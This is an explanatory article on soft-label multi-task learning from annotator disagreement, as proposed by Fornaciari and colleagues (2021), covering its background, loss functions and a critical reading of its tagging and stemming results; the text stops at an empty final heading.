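# Soft-label multi-task learning from annotator disagreement: Fornaciari, Uma, Paun, Plank, Hovy and Poesio (2021)

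## Annotator disagreement and how models were trained on it before 2021

Soft-label multi-task learning is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, on data whose human labellers did not all agree. The classifier learns to predict both the accepted answer for each item and how the labellers' votes were distributed. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at the June 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). Tommaso Fornaciari, the first author, and Dirk Hovy were at Bocconi University in Milan; Alexandra Uma, Silviu Paun and Massimo Poesio were at Queen Mary University of London; and Barbara Plank was at the IT University of Copenhagen. They work in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

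### Labels and the training loss

Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. An annotator picks a class for each item, such as a photograph or a word in a sentence. One expert can label a small dataset alone. According to the survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), larger projects typically collect two or three expert judgments per item and then adjudicate between them. The result is the gold label, a single label that is then treated as correct. Experts are expensive, so many projects use crowdsourcing, paying large numbers of mostly untrained people small sums to label items online. A single label computed from these people's votes, for example by majority, is called a silver label.

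Gold and silver labels are both hard labels. A hard label is a "one-hot" probability distribution, which gives the chosen class probability 1 and every other class 0. A soft label preserves how the votes were split. Suppose five annotators label the part of speech of "stone" in "stone lion", and three choose noun and two choose adjective. The majority vote gives the hard label (1, 0), and the vote shares give the soft label (0.6, 0.4).

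A classifier's output is a distribution too. Training compares that output, *q*, with a target distribution, *p*, and the usual yardstick is cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log q(c)$$

With a one-hot target, every term is zero except the one for the labelled class, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that class. If the model gives "noun" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which keeps falling until the labelled class has all the probability. This pushes the network towards certainty about "stone" just as it does for a word on which all five annotators agreed. Fornaciari and colleagues considered the assumption of a single certain label implausible for complex tasks and a likely cause of overfitting, in which a model fits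 its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement would not matter much if it came only from carelessness, because each item would still have one right class and the only problem would be to find it. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, examined whether this is so for part-of-speech tagging, the basic linguistic task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They had people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and tweets using a set of 12 tags. There were 500 sentences or tweets of each kind, and two annotators tagged each one. They received no guidelines for the hard cases.

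The linguists disagreed over the same distinctions in all three kinds of text. They split between adjective and noun for "stone lion", between adposition (roughly, preposition) and particle for "get out", between pronoun and determiner for "my house", and between adjective and adverb for "see you later". The disagreement patterns of any two kinds of text had a rank correlation between 0.644 and 0.869, which random errors would not produce. Plank and her co-authors then paid 177 crowd workers to tag a Twitter corpus of 14,619 words, collecting five tags for each word. These lay annotators mostly split on the same pairs of tags as the experts, though they seldom had trouble with numerals.

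Systematic disagreement could still be systematic error, so Plank and colleagues also measured how much of it was error. From the newspaper text, they collected 440 pairs of conflicting tags, in which the same word was tagged differently in identical surroundings. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics judged whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicting annotations were errors, which leaves roughly 80% as linguistically debatable. Because annotators agree on most words, the errors made up less than 2% of all annotations. When the researchers showed ten of the examples to nine linguistics faculty members, the nine disagreed about the right analysis of eight.

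These shares come from newspaper text, so they can't be assumed to hold for the crowd's tweets. The crowd workers' majority vote matched the expert tag in 79.54% of cases. Plank and colleagues did not sort the remaining fifth into errors and defensible alternatives, and the share of errors may well be higher among untrained workers. This matters because Fornaciari and colleagues later took their soft labels for tagging from the same crowd.

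The survey by Uma and colleagues describes several reasons for disagreement beyond those seen in part-of-speech tagging. Sometimes the classes overlap. In LabelMe, a collection of photographs, annotators had to choose between "street", "inside city" and "tall building" for pictures that showed all three. Merging the dataset's eight classes into three raised the agreement between majority vote and gold label from 77% to 95%. Other items are hard to label but have one right answer, such as a blurred thumbnail of an animal that is either a cat or a deer. And on some questions, such as whether a tweet is sexist, people hold different views. A 3–2 split produces the same soft label, 0.6 and 0.4, whether it comes from a real ambiguity, a bad photograph or two inattentive workers. Any method that trains on such labels therefore relies on enough of the spread being informative.

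### Earlier ways of dealing with the votes

The oldest way to handle disagreement is to aggregate the annotators' votes into one label. Majority voting does this on the assumption that all annotators are equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption. They were concerned with medical records, where observers give conflicting answers about a patient and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm starts from a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer reports one answer when another is true. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The gain over majority voting depends on the data. In one corpus in the survey, where annotators decided whether a phrase introduces something new or refers back to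 something already mentioned, majority voting agreed with the gold labels 89.54% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 98.14%. On the Twitter tags the figures were 79.69% and 79.13%, so the extra modelling did not help. This is roughly what one would expect if the disagreement there came more from the words themselves than from a few unreliable annotators.

Another option is to keep the single label but use the amount of agreement to set how much an item counts. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, tried two versions on five language tasks, including Twitter tagging and judging whether a word has been correctly reduced to its stem. One version deleted training items with low agreement. The other, which they called soft labelling, made a copy of the item for each label it had received and weighted the copies by the number of votes. Deleting items produced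 statistically significant gains on four of the five tasks. Three of these gains held over the whole test set, but the gain in detecting bias in political blogs appeared only on test items with low agreement. A strict cutoff left too little training data and made the models worse. Soft labelling brought no systematic benefit. Fornaciari and colleagues later wrote that this work showed no consistent improvement from filtering and weighting, which somewhat understates the gains from filtering.

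Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, put disagreement into the training loss itself. Two annotators each tagged the same 500 tweets, and from their choices the researchers estimated how likely annotators are to confuse any given pair of tags. Their tagger corrected itself after each mistake, and they multiplied the size of the correction by

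$$\gamma = 1 - P(\text{one annotator picks the gold tag and the other the predicted tag})$$

The loss is smaller when the model confuses two tags that people often confuse. The new tagger did better than the ordinary one on tweets from other annotation projects, and its tags slightly improved a program that groups words into phrases. Results for recognising names in text were mixed. A major advantage of the method is that 500 doubly tagged tweets are enough to adjust training on a much larger corpus with one label per word. Its weakness is that γ is set for each pair of tags rather than each word, so the penalty for confusing adposition and particle is reduced equally whether the word is hard to tag or clear.

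When every item has several votes, a model can be trained on the vote distribution instead of a hard label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this for images in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 small photographs, about 50 per photograph, and trained eight types of network by cross-entropy against the resulting soft labels. They argue that training aims for a low expected loss on unseen images, and that if people would disagree about an image, a one-hot label misstates the distribution over which that expectation is taken. A one-hot label is the best estimate of that distribution only when every other class has probability zero.

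For "stone", with the target (0.6, 0.4), a model that gives "noun" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, while one that predicts (0.6, 0.4) has the minimum loss of 0.67, so the loss now penalizes overconfidence. (Jamison and Gurevych's weighted copies would add up to the same loss for a network trained by cross-entropy, but their classifiers were not neural networks.) In the experiments of Peterson and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on new images of the same kind. It rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a test set chosen to be very different from the training images, in which zebras, for example, counted as horses. The networks also became more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an image to fool a classifier.

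Language datasets usually have closer to five votes per item than fifty, which makes the vote shares less reliable. If 60% of all possible annotators would call "stone" a noun, the share in a sample of 50 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and in a sample of five by about 22. Even so, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* that training directly on soft labels was also effective in several other tasks and competitive with the leading methods for learning from crowds. The same six people wrote the 2021 paper.

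### Multi-task learning and the gap the authors saw

The remaining line of work keeps each annotator's labels separate and uses multi-task learning, which trains one model on several prediction tasks at once. In a neural network, the tasks usually share the early layers, which turn the raw input into an internal representation, and each task has its own output layer. The tasks' losses are added together, so every task influences the shared layers. Often only one task matters, and the others are auxiliary tasks that serve to improve the shared representation. Their outputs can be discarded after training. Multi-task learning does not always work, because tasks that need different representations can interfere with each other.

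Cohn and Specia (2013), in *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, treated each annotator as a task. The annotators were translators who either scored machine translations for the effort needed to correct them or were timed while editing them. Translators may differ in speed or in tolerance for clumsy grammar without any of them being wrong. The model, a statistical regression method rather than a neural network, learned a separate function for each annotator and the correlations between annotators, so what it learned about one helped to predict the others.

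Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) introduced a neural version in *Deep Learning from Crowds*. They added a "crowd layer" on top of an ordinary classifier, with one matrix per annotator that converts the classifier's class probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. If an annotator habitually marks nouns as adjectives, the matrix can learn this habit so that the classifier doesn't have to. Annotators who skipped an item don't affect the update for that item. After training, the crowd layer is removed and the classifier is used alone. The method therefore still assumes that each item has one true label, which each annotator distorts in their own way. Its output also grows with the number of annotators. With 177 annotators and 12 tags, it needs 2,124 output values, while a single vote distribution needs 12.

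By 2021, researchers had used annotators' votes to find a better hard label, to decide how much an item or a mistake should count, to model individual annotators, and to replace the hard label. Fornaciari and colleagues wanted to predict the distribution of votes while keeping the gold label. They saw evaluation as the main obstacle to using soft labels directly as targets. An accuracy of 87% is easy to interpret, but most measures of the distance between two distributions have no upper bound, so it is hard to tell whether a given value is good, and the field had not settled on one measure. Gold labels are also worth keeping because they can contain information that the votes lack, as when the crowd's majority differs from the experts on a fifth of the words.

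Fornaciari and colleagues named a 2017 study by Lalor and colleagues, who fine-tuned networks on soft labels for part of their data, as the only one they knew of that used soft labels directly. This is odd, given Peterson's experiments and their own paper of the year before. Their proposal was new in a narrower sense, in that a single network would predict the gold label as its main task and the annotators' distribution as an auxiliary task. They could score the main task by accuracy and by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's picks for a class that are right) and recall (the share of that class it finds).

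## How the method turns annotators' votes into a second training target

The network that Fornaciari and colleagues built has two outputs on top of its shared layers, one trained on the gold label and the other on a soft label based on the annotators' votes. Training lowers the sum of two errors:

$$L = -\log q_1(\text{gold}) + D(P, q_2)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy between the gold label and $q_1$, the distribution from the hard-label output. In the second term, $D$ measures how far apart the soft label $P$ and $q_2$, the distribution from the soft-label output, are. The prediction is the most probable class in $q_1$, so new items need no votes. Fornaciari et al. could therefore also test their tagger on a separate dataset that had none.

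### From votes to a soft label

The simplest soft label is each class's share of the votes, or plain normalization, which Peterson and colleagues used for their photographs. Fornaciari and colleagues used softmax, the function with which classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each number and divides by the sum. In the version that Uma and colleagues had published in 2020, the numbers are vote counts, with $v_j$ votes for class $j$:

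$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

In their survey, Uma and colleagues give an example from the Twitter tagging data. Five annotators spread their votes for one word over four tags, and none chose the gold tag, determiner.

| Tag | Votes | Plain normalization | Softmax on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adposition | 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Noun, pronoun, adjective | 1 each | 0.20 each | 0.115 each |
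| Determiner (gold) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Seven other tags | 0 | 0 | 0.04 each |

Under softmax, the eight tags that nobody picked get a combined probability of 0.34, slightly more than the most popular tag. The argument for this is that with five votes and twelve tags, a good tag can go unchosen by chance. In 2020, Uma and colleagues found that nobody had chosen the gold label for 11% of the items in the tagging data and 11% of the LabelMe photographs. But softmax gives every unchosen tag the same probability, determiner as much as verb, so it can't favor the one that is more likely to be right.

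Softmax on counts depends on how many people voted as well as on how they split. Each extra vote multiplies a class's odds against any other class by *e*, about 2.7. On a yes-or-no question, a 3–1 split gives the majority answer 0.88 and a 6–2 split gives it 0.98, although its share of the votes is 75% both times. Over twelve tags, a single vote gives the chosen tag only 0.20, while five unanimous votes give it 0.93. With 177 votes split 170 to 7, the result is practically one-hot, whereas plain normalization would give 0.96 and 0.04. According to the survey, 946 items in the tagging data have far more than the usual five votes, some with 177, because of tutorials for the annotators.

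Fornaciari and colleagues wrote only that they derived the soft labels with softmax, which keeps every label's probability above zero. Anyone reimplementing the 2021 method therefore has to guess whether they applied softmax to vote counts or to proportions. The 2020 formula and the survey's worked example both use counts, although elsewhere the survey describes the same labels as a softmax of "raw proportions". Using proportions means dividing the counts by the number of votes before exponentiating. That number then acts as what Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, call a temperature, which evens out the probabilities when it is above 1. With five votes, a unanimous tag would get 0.20 and each of the other eleven 0.07. For the determiner example, all twelve probabilities would lie between 0.08 and 0.11, which leaves little for a network to learn from. Counts seem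 the more likely reading.

In their 2020 paper, Uma and colleagues compared softmax and normalization by training networks on each kind of soft label, without gold labels, and measuring their accuracy against the gold labels. Softmax did better on tagging (80.03% against 78.99%) and on LabelMe (84.85% against 83.46%), but worse on CIFAR-10H (65.50% against 66.64%), where each photograph has about 50 judgments. One of those photographs shows why. Its gold label is deer, but it received 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse. Normalization keeps the annotators' disagreement visible in the probabilities (0.66, 0.26 and 0.08), while softmax gives dog almost all the probability.

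The survey extended the comparison to three more datasets. Softmax did slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and normalization did slightly better at finding causal relations in medical text. For deciding whether a phrase introduces something new, labels from MACE, a statistical model that estimates which annotators are answering carelessly, led to 92.81% accuracy, about two points more than softmax or normalization. Softmax thus seems to suit data with few votes and low agreement, which describes most of the tagging corpus. But all these figures come from networks with one output. In the two-output network, the gold label already supplies the right tag, so there may be less to gain from giving unchosen tags some probability.

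### Which layers the two tasks share

For tagging, the model uses two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. The first is bidirectional, meaning it processes the sentence from both ends, so its summary at the target word's position describes that word in context. Its inputs are GloVe embeddings, lists of numbers that capture how words are used in a large body of text. The second network processes the characters of the target word, which helps with unfamiliar spellings. The tagger joins the two results and passes them through an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input.

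In the single-task tagger, another attention mechanism and a fully connected layer then produce the tag probabilities. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all its inputs. The multi-task tagger has a separate attention mechanism and fully connected layer for the gold tag and for the soft label, but the two tasks share everything before these.

The stemming network predicts a yes-or-no label for a word paired with a proposed stem. It represents both with the character embeddings from the tagging task and passes them through two convolutional layers, which slide windows of three, four and five characters along the text to detect short patterns. It then applies two attention mechanisms and joins their outputs. Here only the final fully connected layer has a second copy, so the two tasks share almost the whole network.

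As with tagging, the extra output for stemming is much smaller than separate outputs for each annotator, with two values instead of 52 for the 26 people who judged the stems. But it doesn't keep track of who cast which vote, so an unreliable worker's vote counts as much as any other.

### Three measures of the second error

Fornaciari and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The first is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, weighted by the soft label. The second, which they call inverse KL, exchanges the two distributions:

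$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q_2) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{q_2(c)} \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_2\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_2(c)\log\frac{q_2(c)}{P(c)}$$

Both are zero when the prediction equals the soft label and positive otherwise. A network that could match every soft label exactly would therefore end up in the same place with either. Real networks can't, and the two versions differ in which mismatches they make expensive. Suppose the soft label gives noun 0.60, adjective 0.38 and verb 0.02, and compare two imperfect predictions, using natural logarithms:

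| Prediction | Noun | Adjective | Verb | KL | Inverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| Wide | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Standard KL is large when the model gives little probability to a class that many annotators chose, as the narrow prediction does with adjective. Inverse KL is large when the model gives probability to a class that almost no annotators chose, as the wide prediction does with verb. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) uses the terms "zero avoiding" for the first and "zero forcing" for the second.

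Fornaciari et al. (2021) correctly state that standard KL encourages wide predictions and inverse KL narrow ones, but they swap the reasons. They write that standard KL heavily penalizes a model for overestimating classes with little mass in the soft label, which is what inverse KL does. They explain inverse KL by the need to put probability everywhere the soft label has some, but that need comes from standard KL.

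Fornaciari and colleagues expected inverse KL to work better because it would direct the model towards the classes on which annotators might agree. Malinin and Gales had made a related argument in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), about networks that predict a distribution over probability distributions. They argued that when an input is ambiguous, standard KL makes such a network spread its predictions over all the competing answers. In 2022, Uma and colleagues tested inverse KL on real annotations, with the soft label as the only target. On the tagging data, accuracy was nearly the same with inverse KL (79.81%) and standard KL (79.96%). Inverse KL was ahead by 0.19 points on LabelMe, which was not significant, and almost three points behind on CIFAR-10H. These results give little reason to prefer inverse KL in general, but they don't settle how it behaves as an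 auxiliary loss.

The third version is cross-entropy:

$$H(P,q_2) = -\sum_c P(c)\log q_2(c) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q_2)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the soft label, which measures how spread out it is. The 2021 paper leaves out the minus sign in the middle expression. As printed, the formula would reward the network for moving probability away from the annotators' choices, so this is surely a misprint and not the formula used in the experiments. The authors' survey has the correct sign.

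Since $H(P)$ depends only on the votes, changing the network cannot alter it. Cross-entropy and standard KL therefore have the same gradient, the set of slopes that training follows to lower the loss. For each class, the slope with respect to the score the network feeds into its softmax is $q_2(c) - P(c)$. With a soft label of (0.6, 0.4), the minimum is 0.67 for cross-entropy and 0 for KL, but every update is identical. Using either loss gives the same training procedure, though Fornaciari and colleagues wrote only that the two losses "tend to" perform the same. Any gap between their scores comes from random variation between runs or from some detail of the code.

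The same slopes help in judging the decision to add the two losses without weights. The authors thought weights unnecessary because both targets sum to one, which puts the errors on the same scale. For standard KL and cross-entropy this is reasonable, as the slopes for both outputs lie between −1 and 1. Inverse KL is different. If the soft labels are a softmax of counts, it becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_2\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_2(c)\log q_2(c) - \sum_c q_2(c)\,v_c + \text{constant}$$

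The middle sum is the average number of votes for a class, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the loss grows with the number of people who voted. Moving one percentage point of probability from a unanimous tag to a tag without votes adds about 0.05 to the middle part of the loss if five people voted, and about 1.8 if 177 did. A few hundred tutorial words could outweigh many ordinary ones. The paper contains no mention of capping the votes or treating these words separately.

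### Whether the second target softens the first

Fornaciari and colleagues state as a finding in their abstract that the auxiliary task reduces the penalty for errors on ambiguous items and so mitigates overfitting. In their conclusion, they conjecture that predicting soft labels acts as a regularizer, meaning that it curbs overfitting.

The auxiliary task reduces the penalty for an error on an ambiguous word only relative to the penalty for the same error on a clear word. Suppose again that "stone" has noun as its gold tag and a soft label of (0.6, 0.4), and that both outputs wrongly give adjective a probability of 0.9. The hard-label term is 2.30 and the KL term is 0.75, for a total loss of 3.05. If all five annotators had chosen noun, the soft label would be (1, 0) and each term would be 2.30, for a total of 4.61. The loss on the ambiguous word is therefore about two thirds of the loss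 on the clear one, whereas a single-task model has a loss of 2.30 on both. The absolute loss on the ambiguous word is still higher than without the auxiliary task, because the hard-label loss remains in full and the KL term is never negative.

More importantly, the target for $q_1$ has not changed. Even when $q_2$ matches the votes exactly, the first term keeps pushing the probability of noun in $q_1$ towards 1. Whatever softening reaches the actual prediction has to come through the shared layers. In the stemming network, these layers turn each item into a list of numbers, $h$, from which both outputs compute their scores. With KL or cross-entropy, the slope of the total loss with respect to $h$ is

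$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_1^{\top}(q_1 - y) + W_2^{\top}(q_2 - P)$$

where $y$ is the one-hot gold label and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two output layers. The tagger has an extra attention mechanism in each branch, but the two contributions add up in the same way. The second one pushes $h$ to carry information about how the votes were split, so an item that divided the annotators needs a different representation from one that didn't. Features that only help to memorize individual gold labels are of less use for this. That is a believable route to less overfitting.

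The auxiliary task isn't guaranteed to reduce overfitting. The two outputs have separate weights, and $h$ may be rich enough to encode both the gold tag (say, noun) and the vote split (say, three to two). Both loss terms can then reach their minimum without making $q_1$ any less overconfident. Showing that the task reduces overfitting would require comparing performance on training and test items with and without it, or measuring how confident $q_1$ is on ambiguous words. The 2021 paper reports neither.

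Separate outputs do have an advantage where experts and crowd annotators disagree. In the determiner example, the experts' gold label is determiner, but lay annotators often choose adposition. A network with one output has to compromise between the two tags, whereas a network with two outputs can learn how each group labels this kind of word.

### The contrast with label smoothing

Fornaciari and colleagues compare their method with label smoothing, an older regularizer that takes a little probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all classes. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) defines the smoothed probability as $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ for the labelled class and $\varepsilon/K$ for every other class, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the smoothing. With twelve tags and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the labelled tag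 always gets 0.908 and the others 0.008 each, however clear or debatable the word is. Fornaciari and colleagues argue that soft labels lower the model's confidence on unclear items but not on clear ones.

Plain normalization would give a unanimous tag a target of 1. Softmax on the counts gives a unanimous tag with five votes 0.93 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other eleven tags, which is the same target that label smoothing produces at $\varepsilon \approx 0.075$. Words with a clear tag therefore receive some uniform smoothing too, but only in the second output.

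A bigger difference, which Fornaciari and colleagues don't discuss, is where the smoothing acts. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra and colleagues, 2017) shows that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a KL term to the hard-label loss, with the uniform distribution as its target. (The paper's formula has a minus sign before that term where a plus belongs.) Reversing the KL divergence gives a related regularizer, the confidence penalty, which *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) reduces to the negative entropy of the model's output plus a constant. Pereyra and colleagues suggested trying targets other than the uniform distribution, and the annotators' soft label is an obvious candidate.

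In that scheme, however, both terms apply to the same output. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) shows that, for label smoothing, the two terms combine into a single cross-entropy against a blend of the two targets. The same is true when a soft label replaces the uniform distribution. For "stone", an equal blend of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) is (0.8, 0.2), so the loss on the prediction would be lowest when noun has a probability of 0.8. In Fornaciari and colleagues' network, the loss on the prediction is still lowest when that probability is 1.

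## What the 2021 experiments found

Fornaciari and colleagues compared the two-output network with a one-output version of it on two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and stemming. Both datasets are among the five that Jamison and Gurevych used in 2015. The other three had between 100 and 1,041 items, too few to train a neural network.

### Data and procedure

The tagging data are the tweets that experts had tagged and 177 crowd workers then tagged again. Hovy, Plank and Søgaard (2014), in *Experiments with crowdsourced re-annotation of a POS tagging data set*, describe how they collected the crowd's tags. Each worker saw one word at a time, with two words of context on either side, and picked a tag from a menu. Workers earned five cents for every ten words.

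Fornaciari and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on these tweets, dividing the data into five parts and training five times, each time testing on the part they had left out. They also tested the tagger on 200 separate tweets (3,064 words) that Plank and colleagues had sampled from a single day. Three annotators had tagged these without guidelines, and the researchers had then settled the disagreements.

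The stemming data consist of 6,679 pairs, each a word and a proposed stem, with at least four yes-or-no judgments per pair. By majority vote, 4,898 of the stems are right and 1,781 are wrong. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore agree with the majority 73.3% of the time.

A neural network's score varies with its random starting parameters, so the researchers trained every version ten times and averaged the scores. They tested for significance with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test set to estimate how easily the choice of test items could have produced the observed gain. The paper does not give the spread of scores across the ten runs.

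### Results with gold labels

Each cell gives accuracy and then F1, both in percent.

| Model | Tagging, cross-validation | Tagging, separate tweets | Stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 85.73 / 85.00 | 85.84 / 74.56 | 73.59 / 57.57 |
| Multi-task, standard KL | 86.62 / 85.90 | 85.93 / 75.04 | 75.63 / 55.58 |
| Multi-task, inverse KL | 86.55 / 85.88 | 86.29 / 75.04 | 77.09 / 58.41 |
| Multi-task, cross-entropy | 86.76 / 85.98 | 86.27 / 75.13 | 75.26 / 55.92 |

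In cross-validation, the second output raised tagging accuracy by 0.82 to 1.03 points, which removed 6 or 7% of the single-task tagger's errors. F1 rose by about as much, and all these gains were significant at the 1% level.

The gains on the separate tweets were smaller. The largest accuracy gain was 0.45 points, or about 14 of the 3,064 words. With standard KL the gain was 0.09 points, or about three words, and was not significant. The other two accuracy gains were significant only at the 5% level, and none of the F1 gains was significant.

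*What's in a p-value in NLP?* (Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues, 2014), which Plank and Hovy co-wrote, gives reason to be careful with results at the 5% level on a test set this small. The 2021 paper cites it for its significance testing. From simulations, Søgaard and colleagues estimated that more than half of the field's findings with p below 0.05 are likely to be false, and they proposed a cutoff of about 0.0025. They also left a Twitter test set of about 3,000 words out of their comparison of sentence parsers because it was too small for reliable results. Fornaciari and colleagues give only the 5% and 1% thresholds, so readers can't tell which of their results would meet the stricter cutoff.

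Stemming accuracy rose by between 1.67 and 3.50 points, the largest gains with gold labels. But the single-task network, at 73.59%, was hardly better than always answering "yes", assuming the gold labels split roughly like the majority votes. Only inverse KL improved both accuracy and F1. With standard KL and cross-entropy, accuracy rose but F1 fell, by 1.99 and 1.65 points respectively.

Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions when one class is much larger than the other. Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 73.3% but an F1 of only 42%, averaged equally over the two classes, because the F1 for "no" would be zero. The paper does not explain how its F1 was averaged, but the values are so far below the accuracy that the smaller class must count heavily. The most likely explanation for the two falls in F1 is that the multi-task networks predicted "yes" more often. This would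 raise their accuracy but make them worse at spotting bad stems, which is arguably the purpose of a stemming checker.

### Comparison with earlier systems

Fornaciari and colleagues also report that their networks beat the previous state of the art in most cases. They compare their results with Jamison and Gurevych's 78.9% for tagging and 76.6% for stemming, and with Plank and colleagues' 83.6% for the separate tweets.

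The figures from Jamison and Gurevych are their results for soft labelling, which was not their best method. They reached 81.0% on tagging by deleting words with low agreement. On stemming, they reached 79.9% by weighting each majority label by its share of the votes, and their ordinary classifier, trained only on majority votes, reached 79.7%. Both stemming scores are higher than those of any stemming network in the 2021 paper. However, the two papers' scores aren't strictly comparable, because Jamison and Gurevych tested against majority votes rather than separate gold labels.

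The 83.6% came from a perceptron, a much simpler classifier, which Plank and colleagues had trained on a different combination of Twitter data. The single-task network beat it by 2.24 points, and the second output added at most another 0.45, so most of the improvement over the 2014 tagger did not come from using annotator disagreement. Comparing the single-task and multi-task networks is a more useful way to judge the effect of disagreement.

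### The silver-label control

In the gold-label experiments, the single-task network learned from the gold labels alone, while the multi-task network also learned from the crowd's votes. Fornaciari and colleagues checked that the gold labels were not just the majority votes, so the votes were a second source of information. The multi-task network might have done better only because more people had contributed to its training data.

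To rule this out, the researchers retrained both kinds of network with the majority vote as the hard label, but still tested them against the gold labels.

| Model | Tagging, cross-validation | Tagging, separate tweets | Stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 75.22 / 67.01 | 77.81 / 60.59 | 71.34 / 58.85 |
| Multi-task, standard KL | 75.82 / 67.66 | 78.61 / 61.68 | 73.17 / 57.75 |
| Multi-task, inverse KL | 76.00 / 67.76 | 79.16 / 61.94 | 77.47 / 57.85 |
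| Multi-task, cross-entropy | 75.99 / 67.80 | 78.49 / 61.53 | 74.41 / 57.06 |

The multi-task networks were still more accurate, and all nine gains were significant at the 1% level. So the method does not need expert labels alongside the crowd's.

Replacing the gold labels, however, lowered single-task tagging accuracy by 10.5 points in cross-validation, and adding the second output recovered at most 0.78 points. For this tagger, the source of the labels affected accuracy over ten times as much as also learning how the votes were split.

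A large drop is expected, because a tagger that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would agree with the experts on only about 80% of words. Hovy and colleagues found that most of the cases in which no worker chose the expert tag come from a few differences in convention. For example, workers usually tagged a colon as punctuation, while the gold tag was X, the category for leftovers, and they tagged "my" and "your" as pronouns, while the gold tag was determiner. A network that learns the workers' conventions is marked wrong when it applies them.

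The drop is still larger than one might expect from earlier work. When Hovy and colleagues trained an older type of statistical tagger on majority votes instead of expert tags, it lost only two to three points on each of three independent test sets. The single-task network lost eight points on the separate tweets. The network may have fitted the crowd's mistakes more closely, which would have left more errors for the second output to correct. This is only a guess, because the two taggers differ in many other ways.

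In this control, both of the multi-task network's targets come from the same crowd votes. The network still gets more information about each word, because only it learns how the votes were split. So Fornaciari and colleagues are not quite right that it has no potential advantage here.

The method is meant to use the information about disagreement in the soft labels, but the experiments don't show that the network used it. A second output might help even if its target contained nothing about disagreement, for instance because any softer target regularizes the shared layers. Two experiments could have tested this, but the researchers ran neither. They could have shuffled the soft labels among items with the same majority label, so that the targets were still soft but no longer matched the individual words. They could also have trained the single-task network with label smoothing.

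### Whether the method always helped

Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that across tasks, datasets and loss functions, "we always find that our method significantly improves over the STL performance" (STL is the single-task network). This is nearly true for accuracy, which rose in all 18 comparisons in the two tables, significantly in 17. F1 rose significantly in ten of the 18 comparisons, rose without significance in three and fell in five. All five falls were in stemming, in two of the three comparisons with gold labels and all three with silver labels.

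Fornaciari et al. also write that inverse KL gave the best results in all conditions but one. This holds for accuracy, where the exception was tagging with gold labels and inverse KL came last. On F1, inverse KL was the best of the three losses in only three of six conditions, and cross-entropy was best in the rest. Inverse KL stands out only in stemming accuracy, where it beat the next-best loss by 1.5 points with gold labels and 3.1 with silver labels.

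Comparing standard KL with cross-entropy is one way to judge how much such differences mean. The two losses produce the same training updates, so any gap between their scores must come from chance or some detail of the code. The accuracy gaps were 0.12 to 0.34 points for tagging. For stemming, they were 0.37 points with gold labels and 1.24 with silver labels, even after averaging over ten runs.

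By this standard, the tagging gains in cross-validation look real. With gold labels they were around 0.9 points, and the gap between the two equivalent losses was 0.14. The same group later repeated the tagging experiment with 30 runs and also found a gain of about one point. The gains on the separate tweets with gold labels look much weaker, since they ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 points and the gap was 0.34. In stemming with silver labels, standard KL gained 1.83 points and cross-entropy 3.07, although the two should have gained nearly the same amount.

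This is a rough gauge, because each condition has only one such pair and some of the gap may not be noise. For example, if the code averaged one loss over the classes and summed the other, the second task would have had a different weight in the two versions. Still, some of the stemming results are odd enough to suggest instability. With inverse KL, the network trained on majority votes scored slightly higher against the gold labels (77.47%) than the network trained on the gold labels themselves (77.09%).

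### Which items the second output helped with

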